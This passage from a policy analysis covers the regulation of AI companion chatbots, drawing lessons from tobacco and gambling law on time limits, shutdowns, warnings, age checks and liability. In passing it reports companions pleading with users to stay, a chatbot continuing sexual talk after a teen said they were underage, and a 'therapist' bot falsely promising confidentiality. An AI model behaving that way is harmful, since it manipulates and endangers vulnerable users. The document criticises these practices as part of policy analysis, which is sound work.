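Making the limit a default is probably the best part of the design, because evidence from gambling suggests that few parents would switch it on themselves. But parents may switch it off as soon as a child complains. Nobody knows how many will, so the state should ask companies for the figure, broken down by the child's age.

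A child has several ways round the limit:

- **Several apps.** The two hours apply to all the companions that one company controls. A child who uses three companies' products can talk for six hours a day.
- **Borrowed accounts.** A child can use an older brother's account, or claim to be an adult if the age check is weak.
- **Short breaks.** The law's definitions do not specify how long a break has to be before a new session starts. If one minute is enough, the one-hour limit does little, though the daily limit still applies.

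The phone's operating system could enforce a limit on total minutes across all apps, which would deal with the first problem. The limit would not cover a friend's phone or a school laptop, and whoever ran it would learn which companions a child used.

The limit can also restrict uses other than companionship. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may count as a companion, so a 15-year-old who spends 90 minutes on chemistry homework would have half an hour left. A parent who raises the limit for homework also allows more time for companionship. The state could let companies exempt a separate study mode if testers confirm that it has no persona and cannot hold personal conversations.

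A two-hour cap is therefore likely to reduce long sessions on any one app, mostly among children whose parents support it. It is unlikely to do much more, and staying under two hours does not mean a child is safe.

### When a companion disappears

The strictest limit on availability is to shut a companion down. Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its users' personas on 30 June 2026, and Doubao and Qwen did the same in July. On the social platform Rednote, some users mourned personas they had trained over years to speak like a dead partner. Others were angry about losing a persona they had come to see as a lover. Some parents of small children were relieved.

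Just Security reports these reactions but does not count them, so it is unclear how many people suffered or for how long. It is also unclear how many moved to other apps. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, which relies largely on users or their guardians to turn on the mode for minors. A child who moved there could easily have ended up with less protection than before.

When Norway removed its slot machines, players lost a pastime, but for some of the Chinese users the closure was more like a bereavement, because they were mourning a particular companion. A regulator should count that grief as a harm of the rule, even if it expects the rule to do more good than harm.

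Companies had 96 days to prepare between the publication of the Chinese rule and the day it took effect, but users got ten days' notice, so most of the haste was avoidable. A rule can set a minimum notice period for users as well as for companies.

No study has tested how best to close a companion, but a phased exit might work as follows:

1. On the first day, the company announces the closing date outside the chat, stops creating new companions and stops charging for existing ones.
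2. For the next 60 days, users can carry on and download their conversations. The companion answers questions about the closure honestly, and may not plead with users or recommend another of the company's products.
3. In the last 30 days, the company lowers the daily time limit in steps and offers users a final conversation. It also gives them the contact details of a support service staffed by people.

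A final conversation would probably matter to many users, since many participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues wanted to say goodbye after only a month.

The case for lowering the time limit in steps is weaker. A gradual exit might keep users from rushing to an unregulated app, but they would spend longer with the product, a trade-off much like the one Hatsukami and colleagues found with nicotine. Where the product is dangerous, for instance because it sends sexual messages to children, the regulator should end their access at once, despite the distress this causes.

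## Requiring warnings, reminders and advertising limits

Lawmakers can often agree to require a notice when they cannot agree on a cap, because a notice costs companies little and still lets people use the product. Some notices tell people a fact, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Others interrupt use to give people a chance to stop. Limits on advertising aim to reduce the number of people who start or come back. A smoker can know every risk on the packet and still smoke twenty a day, so evidence that a measure informs people is weak evidence that it gets them to pause or keeps them from starting or coming back.

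### Cigarette warnings and plain packs

Warnings teach people facts. Hammond and colleagues (2006) surveyed 9,058 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia when only Canadian packs warned about impotence. The odds that a smoker knew of this risk were 2.7 times as high in Canada as in the other three countries. American packs had carried a small text warning on the side since 1966, but there is little good evidence that it made people smoke less.

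The evidence for picture warnings is better. Brewer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to have either pictures on the front and back of their packs or text on the side. Over four weeks, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group, or about one extra quitter for every 53 smokers given picture warnings. A smaller, three-month trial by Strong and colleagues (2021) found that pictures made smokers think more about quitting but did not change how much they smoked.

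Estimates of how much picture warnings reduce smoking across a whole country vary widely. Huang, Chaloupka and Fong (2014) compared smoking in Canada, which introduced the warnings in 2001, with smoking in the United States, and credited the warnings with lowering the smoking rate by 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points. The FDA also used Canada's experience, but in 2011 it predicted a fall of only 0.088 points in the United States. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how much Canadians would have smoked without the warnings, since taxes and other policies changed too.

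In December 2012, Australia went further by removing logos and brand colours from packs and enlarging the picture warning to 75% of the front. Calls to the quitline in New South Wales rose by 78%, but the effect on smoking was modest. The government's 2016 review attributed about a quarter of the fall in smoking over nearly three years, or 0.55 percentage points, to the new packs. It could not separate the effect of the plain design from that of the larger warnings. France introduced plain packs in 2017, and a national survey found that the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had tried smoking fell from 26.3% in 2016 to 20.8% in 2017. That comparison has no control group and covers only one year.

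### Advertising bans

The United States banned cigarette adverts from television and radio in 1971. Companies moved their advertising money to print and billboards. Most of the anti-smoking adverts that broadcasters had been required to run to balance the cigarette adverts also disappeared, so the ban may have helped the industry.

Saffer and Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive advertising bans cut tobacco consumption by about 6%, while partial bans had little or no effect. Blecher (2008) found larger reductions in 30 developing countries, 23.5% for comprehensive bans and 13.6% for limited ones. Smoking is often already unpopular in countries that ban all tobacco advertising, which could explain some of the apparent effect, and Nelson (2003) found no significant effect in rich countries after trying to allow for this. The evidence from gambling is no clearer,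 because Norway's advertising restrictions coincided with several other measures.

A partial ban on adverts for companions would probably just shift advertising spending to influencers and app stores. A comprehensive ban would be hard to defend in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2001 struck down a Massachusetts rule that would have barred outdoor tobacco adverts within 1,000 feet of schools, an area covering about 90% of Boston.

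Companies can also promote companions by sending notifications to people who have already installed the app, which cigarette makers could not do. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off push notifications for children by default, which may matter more than any limit on billboards. It also bars them from using personal information from a child's conversations to target adverts inside the chat, but they may still show an advert for trainers to a child who has just mentioned wanting some. This protects privacy, but companies still have an incentive to prolong the chat.

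### Slogans, pop-ups and alerts for gamblers

British bookmakers' best-known warning was "When the fun stops, stop". For years they printed "fun" in the largest letters. Newall and colleagues (2022) had people gamble real money on online roulette with or without the slogan and found no evidence that it made them bet less.

Messages during play do slightly better. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online casino that began showing a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but they were still fewer than 1% of those who reached it. In a later study, Auer and Griffiths compared the plain pop-up with one that added that few people play so long and that playing on does not improve the odds. The share who stopped roughly doubled, from 0.67% to 1.39%, but remained small.

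From March 2014, machines in British betting shops alerted players who had spent £250 or played for 30 minutes. *ABB Code for Responsible Gambling and Player Protection* (Salis, Wardle and colleagues, 2015) evaluated these alerts together with the rest of the bookmakers' new code. The evaluation "did not find any statistical evidence" of an effect on four outcomes, according to PoliticsHome's *Bookmaker measures fail to protect FOBT problem gamblers*, a campaigning piece that quotes it. Only about one session in ten triggered an alert, so if one alerted player in twenty had stopped early, only 0.5% of all sessions would have changed, which would barely affect an average. But one of the four outcomes was the share of sessions in which players used more than £250 in cash, where an effect should have been easiest to see.

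The bookmakers' association told The Independent that the research covered only the first four weeks. The complaint is fair, although people usually pay most attention to a new message in its first few weeks.

A forced break may even make people keener to continue. Blaszczynski and colleagues (2016) interrupted students during simulated blackjack, and those who had the longest break reported the strongest cravings afterwards.

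### What companion laws require

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with companion laws at the start of September. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI. Some require this only at the start, and others require it repeatedly. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027.

| Law | Notice | Who gets it |
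|---|---|---|
| New York, in force | Not a human: at the start, then at least every three hours | Everyone |
| California's first statute | AI notice and advice to take a break at least every three hours | Users the company knows are minors |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | AI notice repeated "periodically", plus usage reminders | Children |
| China, in force | AI notice, break reminder after two hours, and a warning when the company detects overdependence | Everyone |
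| EU AI Act, from August 2026 | AI notice | Everyone |

California's adults get an AI notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human.

Adam's Law deletes the three-hour reminder. A one-hour limit on sessions would make the reminder redundant unless a parent lifted the limit. But the new duties start on 1 July 2027, while the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule, because nothing in the amended section postpones it. The state may therefore require no break reminder for children during those six months.

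Reminders at long intervals also miss many people at risk. Someone who loses sleep to forty minutes of chat a night would never see a reminder that appears after two or three hours. China's warning for users found to be overdependent could reach that person, if the company can detect overdependence reliably.

### Whether "this is an AI" addresses the harm

Most users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. The second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI.

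| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though nearly everyone remembered it, whereas disclosing the purpose halved the chatbot's influence. The experiment tested a single short conversation about politics, so its results may not apply to someone who has talked to the same character for a year. A purpose notice could also make people more sceptical of a companion without making them leave it. After the two rounds that everyone had to complete, people who had read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label (3.4 against 3.0), perhaps because they were arguing back.

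Knowledge does not seem to prevent attachment either. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' accounts of relying too much on companions. They found that teenagers still felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) quotes a Reddit user with an AI partner who wrote, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". This user has no mistaken belief about software that a label could correct.

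Some researchers still favour reminders. Shen, who studied Reddit posts about chatbot addiction, says in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that some users do not know the chatbot isn't real, and her team suggests reminders within the chat. These users may well include young children and people with delusions, whom surveys of paid adult volunteers are unlikely to reach. Rauh and colleagues doubt that a one-off notice is enough for apps built around frequent, intimate conversation. A notice at the start is easy to provide and worth keeping for the people it informs, but the case for repeating it every few hours to adults who already know the chatbot isn't real is much weaker.

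### When a reminder could hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, two American researchers, argue that repeated reminders might do harm. An isolated person who feels supported only by their companion may feel lonelier when told that it isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* also reports their argument that a reminder could strengthen the bond it was meant to loosen, because people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, and confiding deepens attachment. In the worst case, a reminder might prompt thoughts of leaving this world to join the companion. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

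This opinion paper does not measure how often any of this happens, but its advice to study when to send a reminder and when to hold it back is sensible. The three-hour notice is timed without regard to the conversation, so it could arrive in the middle of a confession.

Researchers have only begun to test notices shown during a chat. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compares briefing people beforehand with warning them when a manipulative tactic appears. It also compares dismissible prompts with ones that require an answer. Its participants planned a trip and researched a presentation, so they had no attachment to the chatbot. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), American users of ChatGPT and Claude saw warnings in their own chats for about a week. The study could not establish whether their behaviour changed or whether they would keep noticing the warnings once the novelty wore off. Lawmakers most need to know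 how break reminders affect lonely people who are attached to a companion, and neither experiment tests this.

### How far American law lets the state compel a warning

Forcing a company to print a message is compelled speech under the First Amendment. Courts are most lenient when the message is "purely factual and uncontroversial", a standard from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. The requirement then only has to be reasonably connected to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. For other commercial messages, the state generally has to show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest.

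Courts have reviewed picture warnings on cigarettes under both standards. Congress ordered the warnings in 2009, and the FDA chose nine in 2011. A federal appeals court in Washington struck them down in 2012 under the stricter test, saying the agency had not offered "a shred of evidence" that they would reduce smoking. The FDA's own estimate, that they would lower the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, had hurt its case.

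The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven pictures of specific diseases, which would cover the top half of each pack's front and back. This time it said its aim was to inform people. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, accepted the pictures as factual and uncontroversial, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. But in January 2025 a Texas judge postponed the rule because Congress had specified nine warnings and the agency had written eleven. That left American packs with the text warnings Congress wrote in 1984. The case may have changed since then, so a drafter relying on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would need to check its current status.

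Two weeks before it upheld the graphic cigarette warnings, the Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas requirement that pornography sites warn visitors that pornography is "potentially biologically addictive". The court found the science too contested for the lenient standard. A warning that AI companions are addictive would probably meet the same objection, since psychiatrists have not accepted such a diagnosis, but a reminder that the user is talking to an AI should pass easily.

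A statement of purpose falls in between. It is factual if the company's training and launch records support it, which is another reason for a regulator to obtain them. After Judge Kessler found fraud, the cigarette companies had to publish a similar statement, that they had designed cigarettes to make them more addictive. But she based her order on a trial record, which a legislature writing one sentence for every companion company would not have. If companies write their own statements, some will produce wording that is accurate but misleading, as "light" was on cigarettes.

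### A notice worth testing

The gambling results suggest that a standard reminder on a timer will have very little effect. A notice that is based on the user's own plans and includes a fact they do not already know is more likely to work. The following design is untested.

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A stopping time that the app asks every user to choose at sign-up, or midnight for those who choose none |
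| Exception | If the user is in distress, hold the notice back and offer crisis help where needed |
| Wording | "You planned to stop at 11:30. It is now 11:40. We choose between versions of this app partly by how often people come back." |
| Buttons | "Stop for tonight" and "Carry on", in the same size |
| Voice | The app shows the notice outside the chat, and the character may not comment on it |
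| First outcome | Whether the user stops within five minutes and stays away until morning |
| Main outcome | Night-time minutes on all companion apps, and harm from use, after three months |
| Safety check | Loneliness and distress each week, reported separately for people who were lonely at the start |

The sentence about versions may appear only in apps for which it is true. The regulator should compare the notice with no notice and with the standard "You are talking to an AI, consider taking a break". Also testing the notice without the sentence about the company's purpose would show whether that sentence adds to the notice's effect.

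The trial has to be large. If the standard reminder makes 0.67% of people stop and the new one 1.39%, as in the casino study, the regulator would need about 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in severe distress from 1% to 1.5%, it would need about 7,700 in each group. A trial just large enough to show that the new reminder works could easily miss that it was hurting one user in 200.

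## Setting an age limit and checking age

A reminder leaves the decision to the user, and few lawmakers want a 13-year-old to make it. Cigarettes and gambling have had minimum ages for generations, mainly for two reasons.

People who start smoking young are more likely to become dependent. In 2015 the US Institute of Medicine reported that about 90% of adults who had ever smoked daily first tried a cigarette before they were 19. That figure alone doesn't show that starting early causes dependence, since children who smoke at 13 may differ from their classmates in other ways. Kendler and colleagues (2013) avoided much of this problem by comparing identical twins who started smoking regularly at different ages. The twin who started earlier tended to be more dependent. AI companions are too new for anyone to have run a comparable study.

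A minor's consent also counts for less. Most legal systems leave it to adults to decide whether to talk to a companion for four hours a night, but they would not hold a 14-year-old to a phone contract. This argument weakens as children get older, yet a single cut-off at 18 treats a 17-year-old the same as a nine-year-old.

### Raising the tobacco age to 21

Needham, a town near Boston, raised its tobacco age to 21 in 2005. Kessel Schneider and colleagues (2016) compared its high-school students with those in 16 nearby communities that had not. From 2006 to 2010, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7% in Needham and from 15% to 12% elsewhere. Hansen and colleagues (2023) linked similar statewide laws to a fall of about three percentage points in smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds.

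Smoking also fell among 16- and 17-year-olds, although shops could not legally sell to them before the change either. Many teenagers get cigarettes from slightly older friends, and an 18-year-old classmate could no longer buy them legally. The places that acted early may have been more committed to tobacco control in general, so the laws may not explain the whole decline. Congress raised the age nationwide in December 2019, which left no states for comparison, and the pandemic began a few months later.

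An age limit also depends on shops obeying it. US states have to send under-age buyers into shops and keep the share that sell them tobacco below 20%, or risk losing federal money. The national share fell from 40% in 1997 to under 10% in 2013. Shops that fail repeatedly face rising fines and eventually an order to stop selling tobacco.

Better compliance with age limits does not always reduce teenage smoking. Rigotti and colleagues (1997) followed six Massachusetts communities, three of which enforced the law with regular test purchases. After two years, 82% of shops in those three refused to sell to minors, compared with 45% in the others, yet teenagers smoked as much as before. A teenager needs only one willing shop or older friend to get cigarettes. However, DiFranza and colleagues (2009), using national data over a longer period, linked better compliance to less daily smoking.

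Older friends and siblings may do even more to help minors get around age limits on AI companions than on cigarettes. A friend has to keep buying cigarettes for a minor, but an older brother who passes a facial age check once can give the child access indefinitely, unless the company checks again.

### Bans that rise with the buyer's birth year

Some governments have tried to stop a generation from ever legally buying tobacco. New Zealand passed such a law in 2022 for everyone born from 2009 onwards, but a new government repealed it in February 2024, before it had stopped any sales. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill uses the same birth year. The House of Commons passed it in March 2025, with the sales ban due to start on 1 January 2027, when the oldest people affected turn 18. The final text and start date need checking, but there cannot be any results yet. The Maldives began enforcing a similar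 ban in November 2025, also too recently to judge its effects.

A minimum age that rises every year suits a product that a government wants to eliminate. AI companions benefit some users, so there is little reason to ban today's 15-year-olds from using them for life.

### Age checks in gambling

In 2009 the Gambling Commission tested 100 British betting shops with a 17-year-old customer, and 98 accepted the bet. Shops improved once the tests became regular. Online gambling companies used to have 72 hours after registration to check a customer's age. Since May 2019 they have had to check before the customer can deposit money or gamble.

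Gambling companies can check age more easily than AI companion companies can. Gamblers have to pay, so the company can compare their names and addresses with financial records, and most children fail that check. Users of a free companion have to give only an email address.

Even good age checks don't stop children from using products that the checks don't cover. In the Gambling Commission's 2024 survey, 27% of British 11- to 17-year-olds had spent their own money on gambling in the past year, mostly on arcade machines open to children or on bets with friends and family.

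### Exclude, restrict, or restrict everyone first

A companion company can exclude minors, offer them a restricted version, or give everyone the restricted version until they show they are adults.

Excluding children is the simplest rule to state, but it does the most damage when the age check is wrong, because a child who gets past the check receives the full adult product. Children who are kept out also lose the harmless uses.

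A restricted version gives children less reason to lie about their age if it is worth using. On Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, the mode for minors keeps only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical-Chinese tutor and a homework helper. A teenager who came for company will probably look for a way out. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, released in August 2026, keeps much more of the product. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) reports that OpenAI automatically moves registered users to teen accounts when its system judges them to be under 18. The restrictions also have to work, but *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by October a watchdog group had found that some did not and had called the product an "unacceptable risk" to children.

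Restricting all users by default protects children whom no check has identified, but adults then have to prove their age or accept a product designed for children.

### The rules in California, New York and China

California's Adam's Law requires a company either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections for children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly get the age from the phone's operating system, which collects it when someone sets up the account and then sends the app an age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A web browser may not send this signal, in which case the company must make its own reasonable determination. Draft regulations would accept face scans, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not the user's word.

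The age signal may be little more reliable than asking the user, because it starts as an age that someone typed into a phone. It should work well when a parent sets up a young child's device, but it will work badly for a 15-year-old who sets up their own.

In October 2026 New York's governor signed the bill that bans a similar list of features to California's. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have only until 1 January 2027 to prepare. Under the text from the New York State Senate, companies must keep the banned features off for every user until they have established that the user is not a minor. They may take a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. This is sensible, because few adults would lie to get the restricted version.

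China forbids companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Just Security reports that users under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of age | Device signal; on the web, a separate check | A choice of methods, at least one that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous | ID or phone number, in theory |
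| If the age is unknown | Protections for children apply | Banned features stay off | Varies by app; on Maoxiang, the mode for minors is not the default |
| Role of parents | Can change time and memory defaults, and block a child under 16 | No power to lift the restrictions | Must consent for under-14s |

California's law also gives companies a reason to exclude children. As Eichen and Leong point out, a company that excludes them only has to check ages and publish how it does so. One that admits children has to assess risks, build parental controls and, above a certain size, pay for audits. A small company with a fairly safe product may decide that teenagers are not worth the expense.

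### What happened after Character.AI barred minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), it would limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit. It also promised them other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, it checked ages by combining its own tools with those of Persona, an identity-checking company.

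Kentucky's attorney general sued the company six weeks after the ban took effect. The complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, and that Stories, a feature left open to minors, let them set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use the app, also describes signing up with a false age as easy.

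A large coalition of state attorneys general made similar complaints in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their court notice, in which they say the ban reaches only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors. By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts and had given an age under 18 for over 2.1 million of them, or about 10%. The true share was probably higher, since the states believe the company classed many minors as adults.

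The states filed that notice because Character.AI had gone bankrupt. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company blamed legal costs in part and described the business as unsustainable even without those costs. Its court papers therefore don't support the conclusion that a companion company cannot survive without teenagers. On 2 December a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and the app is to keep running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The states had warned that a buyer could reverse the ban because it was voluntary.

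Nobody knows whether the ban helped the teenagers it affected. Some presumably stopped using AI companions, while others lied about their age or moved to another app. The company's count of minors would fall in all three cases. A regulator who orders such a ban should survey a group of teenagers before and after it, including those who leave the app.

### How minors get past the checks

The obvious way around an age limit is to type a false birthdate, and face scans were supposed to prevent that. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) studied children facing new age limits on social media. The children saw the rule mainly as two technical obstacles, a birthdate form and a selfie, and many thought the companies were making only a superficial effort. One child had given TikTok their real age and was still not affected, and some services could be used without an account.

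Companies also ignore evidence they already have of a user's age. In one account that Namvarpour and colleagues found, a teenager told a companion during role play that they were underage, and the chatbot continued to use sexual language. A rule can require companies to act when a user says this. That requires no face scan, and it catches some children whom a scan wrongly judged to be adults.

The regulator could run the equivalent of a test purchase by having teenagers try to open adult accounts, with their parents' permission and without going on to use them. It could publish each company's failure rate and raise the penalty each time a company fails. The testers should also try using an older friend's selfie, since other teenagers will use one to get past the age check.

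### Errors per 100,000 users

Face-based age estimation lets some minors through as adults and mistakes some adults for minors. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested a system on 283,515 images. With an exact cut-off at 18, the system misclassified 5.67% of minors as adults and 2.35% of adults as minors.

If an app had 100,000 users and 10% were minors, as in Character.AI's declared figures, the system would miss 567 minors (10,000 × 0.0567) and wrongly restrict 2,115 adults (90,000 × 0.0235).

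These rates are too optimistic for a companion app. An ID system photographs toddlers and pensioners, whom software can easily place on the right side of 18, whereas most of an app's users are close to that age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites tests by the US standards agency NIST in which the best systems of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. Newer systems may do better, but *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers have few images of people near the age limits to test them on, because access to images of children's faces is restricted.

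The second and third rows below therefore assume that age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with an average error of three years (a standard deviation of about 3.75 years). Half of the 10,000 minors are 13½ and half are 16½. Half of the 90,000 adults are 21 and half are 30.

| Users and cut-off | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Rates from the ID test, cut-off at 18 | 567 | 2,115 |
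| Young users, cut-off at 18 | about 2,300 | about 9,600 |
| Young users, cut-off at 25 | about 60 | about 42,700 |

In the second row, the system accepts 34% of the 16½-year-olds as adults, because it only has to overestimate their age by a year and a half. More than half of the people it restricts are adults. Shops deal with such errors by asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, and the system in the third row does the same. It misses hardly any minors, but nearly half of all adults have to prove their age in another way.

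The right cut-off depends on what happens to people on each side of it. If adults who fail the scan lose the app, failing 42,700 of them is a very serious drawback. If they only get a companion that does not plead with them to stay, many may not bother to appeal. The figures don't account for minors who pass the scan using someone else's face, so the true number of minors missed would be higher in every row.

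### Objections about privacy and access

To identify minors, a company has to check the age of every user, including adults. People tell companions things they would not tell a friend, and a face scan or passport links what they said to their name. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues left a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared being hacked or identified.

Companies can lose control of the data they collect. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that users' private conversations were among the assets offered for sale or licence in Character.AI's bankruptcy. One of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, had promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me".

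Lawmakers have partly answered the privacy objection. New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately and forbids any other use of it. California's signal gives the app the user's age bracket but no identity document. These measures don't protect the user's conversations, so a drafter should also limit the sale of chat records. Adam's Law does this for children's records from July 2027.

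One objection to age verification and blanket bans is that they would cut children off from beneficial tools. Ambrose (2026) makes this argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and adds that both measures failed on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council went further, saying New York's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology.

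The objection is strong against a complete ban. Some teenagers in the accounts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied felt the restrictions had taken away a way of coping, and asked for alternatives and time to adjust. One user recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material instead of a complete ban. The objection is much weaker against a restricted version that still helps with homework and answers questions about bullying. But parental controls alone would be a poor substitute, given how few gamblers use optional limits.

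American courts may also limit age rules. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because minors have free-speech rights too. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, reasoning that states may keep children from sexual material. A rule requiring age checks before sexual role play is close to the Texas law, so it is easier to defend than one requiring them before any friendly conversation.

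### Adults who become dependent

An age limit does not protect a compulsive user of 35. According to an industry prediction that Just Security cites, people aged 18 to 24 make up about 65% of users in China's companion market. Most of the users an American-style rule leaves out are therefore not much older than those it protects. A girl can lose her time limit and her protection from flattery on the day she turns 18, even though her companion and her habits haven't changed.

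Protection could end more gradually. Britain's lower stake limit for online slots covers adults up to 24, and a rule for AI companions could keep its ban on pleading with users who try to leave in force up to the same age, or for everyone. New York's default will also cover adults who never prove their age, though those strongly attached to a companion have the most reason to prove it. China's ban on inducing dependence already applies at every age.

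## Making companies liable for harmful design

Age rules don't protect adults, but adults can still sue. Liability lets a company design its product as it likes but makes it pay for the harm it causes, so lawmakers don't have to foresee every tactic. It works slowly, though. American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and the companies paid nothing substantial until the late 1990s.

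### Four ways to sue over a design

| Theory | What the plaintiff has to show | Possible claim against a companion company |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous, usually because a safer design was feasible | The chatbot pleaded with users to stay, when a plain goodbye would have cost nothing |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users | The company's own data linked long sessions to distress, and it kept quiet |
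| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would | It released an update despite its testers' objections |
| Deceptive practice | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them | It advertised the app as safe for teenagers when its tests suggested otherwise |

People who sue over a defect, a missing warning or negligence must show that it caused their injury. That is difficult if they were already lonely or depressed when they installed the app. A state that sues over deception usually doesn't have to prove injury to anyone, and it can collect a penalty for each violation. This helps explain why state attorneys general rely heavily on consumer protection law.

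### How smokers lost, and how the states won

By the usual count, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1994. They won only twice, and appeal courts overturned both victories. The companies disputed that smoking had caused the plaintiffs' illnesses, but also argued that everybody knew the risks. They refused to settle, and many plaintiffs ran out of money.

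Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages in a smoker's lawsuit against the industry, but also found her 80% responsible for her illness. An appeals court threw out the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that smokers could still sue for fraud, but that the federal law on warning labels protected companies from claims that they should have warned smokers more clearly after 1969. The family then dropped the case.

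Internal documents weakened that defence. In 1994 Merrell Williams, a former paralegal at a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, leaked thousands of pages of the company's papers. In one from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Earlier in the spring of 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

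Mississippi sued tobacco companies in May 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Because the states sued over their own costs, the companies could not blame the plaintiff for choosing to smoke. States could also afford a long case. Minnesota forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages of documents before settling in 1998 for more than $6 billion.

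In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had settled separately. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and to publish the documents from the lawsuits.

In its racketeering case against tobacco companies, the federal government sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court held that the law allowed only orders that prevent future violations. In 2006, Judge Kessler banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the corrections reached newspapers and television in November 2017.

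### Price and public knowledge

The 1998 tobacco settlement reduced smoking mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. The largest companies immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. A pack cost roughly $2, so at a price elasticity of −0.4, consumption should have fallen by about 8%. Sloan and Trogdon (2004) estimated that by 2002 the settlement had cut smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5% among people between those ages. Levy and Meara (2006) found a much smaller fall in smoking among pregnant women than earlier research on prices had predicted.

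The marketing limits probably contributed less. Cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, most of it on discounts that offset part of the price rise. The states have usually spent less than 3% of their settlement and tobacco tax money on preventing smoking. The settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so the states lose money when people quit.

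A settlement like the one with tobacco companies couldn't raise the price of a free AI companion, so its main benefit would probably be public knowledge. The tobacco archive now holds more than 14 million documents, and much of what researchers know about nicotine targets and ventilated filters comes from it. Nobody has measured how far that knowledge reduced smoking, but it helped later plaintiffs and regulators. A state that settles with a companion company should therefore insist that the company's reward definitions and launch records be published, with users' conversations removed.

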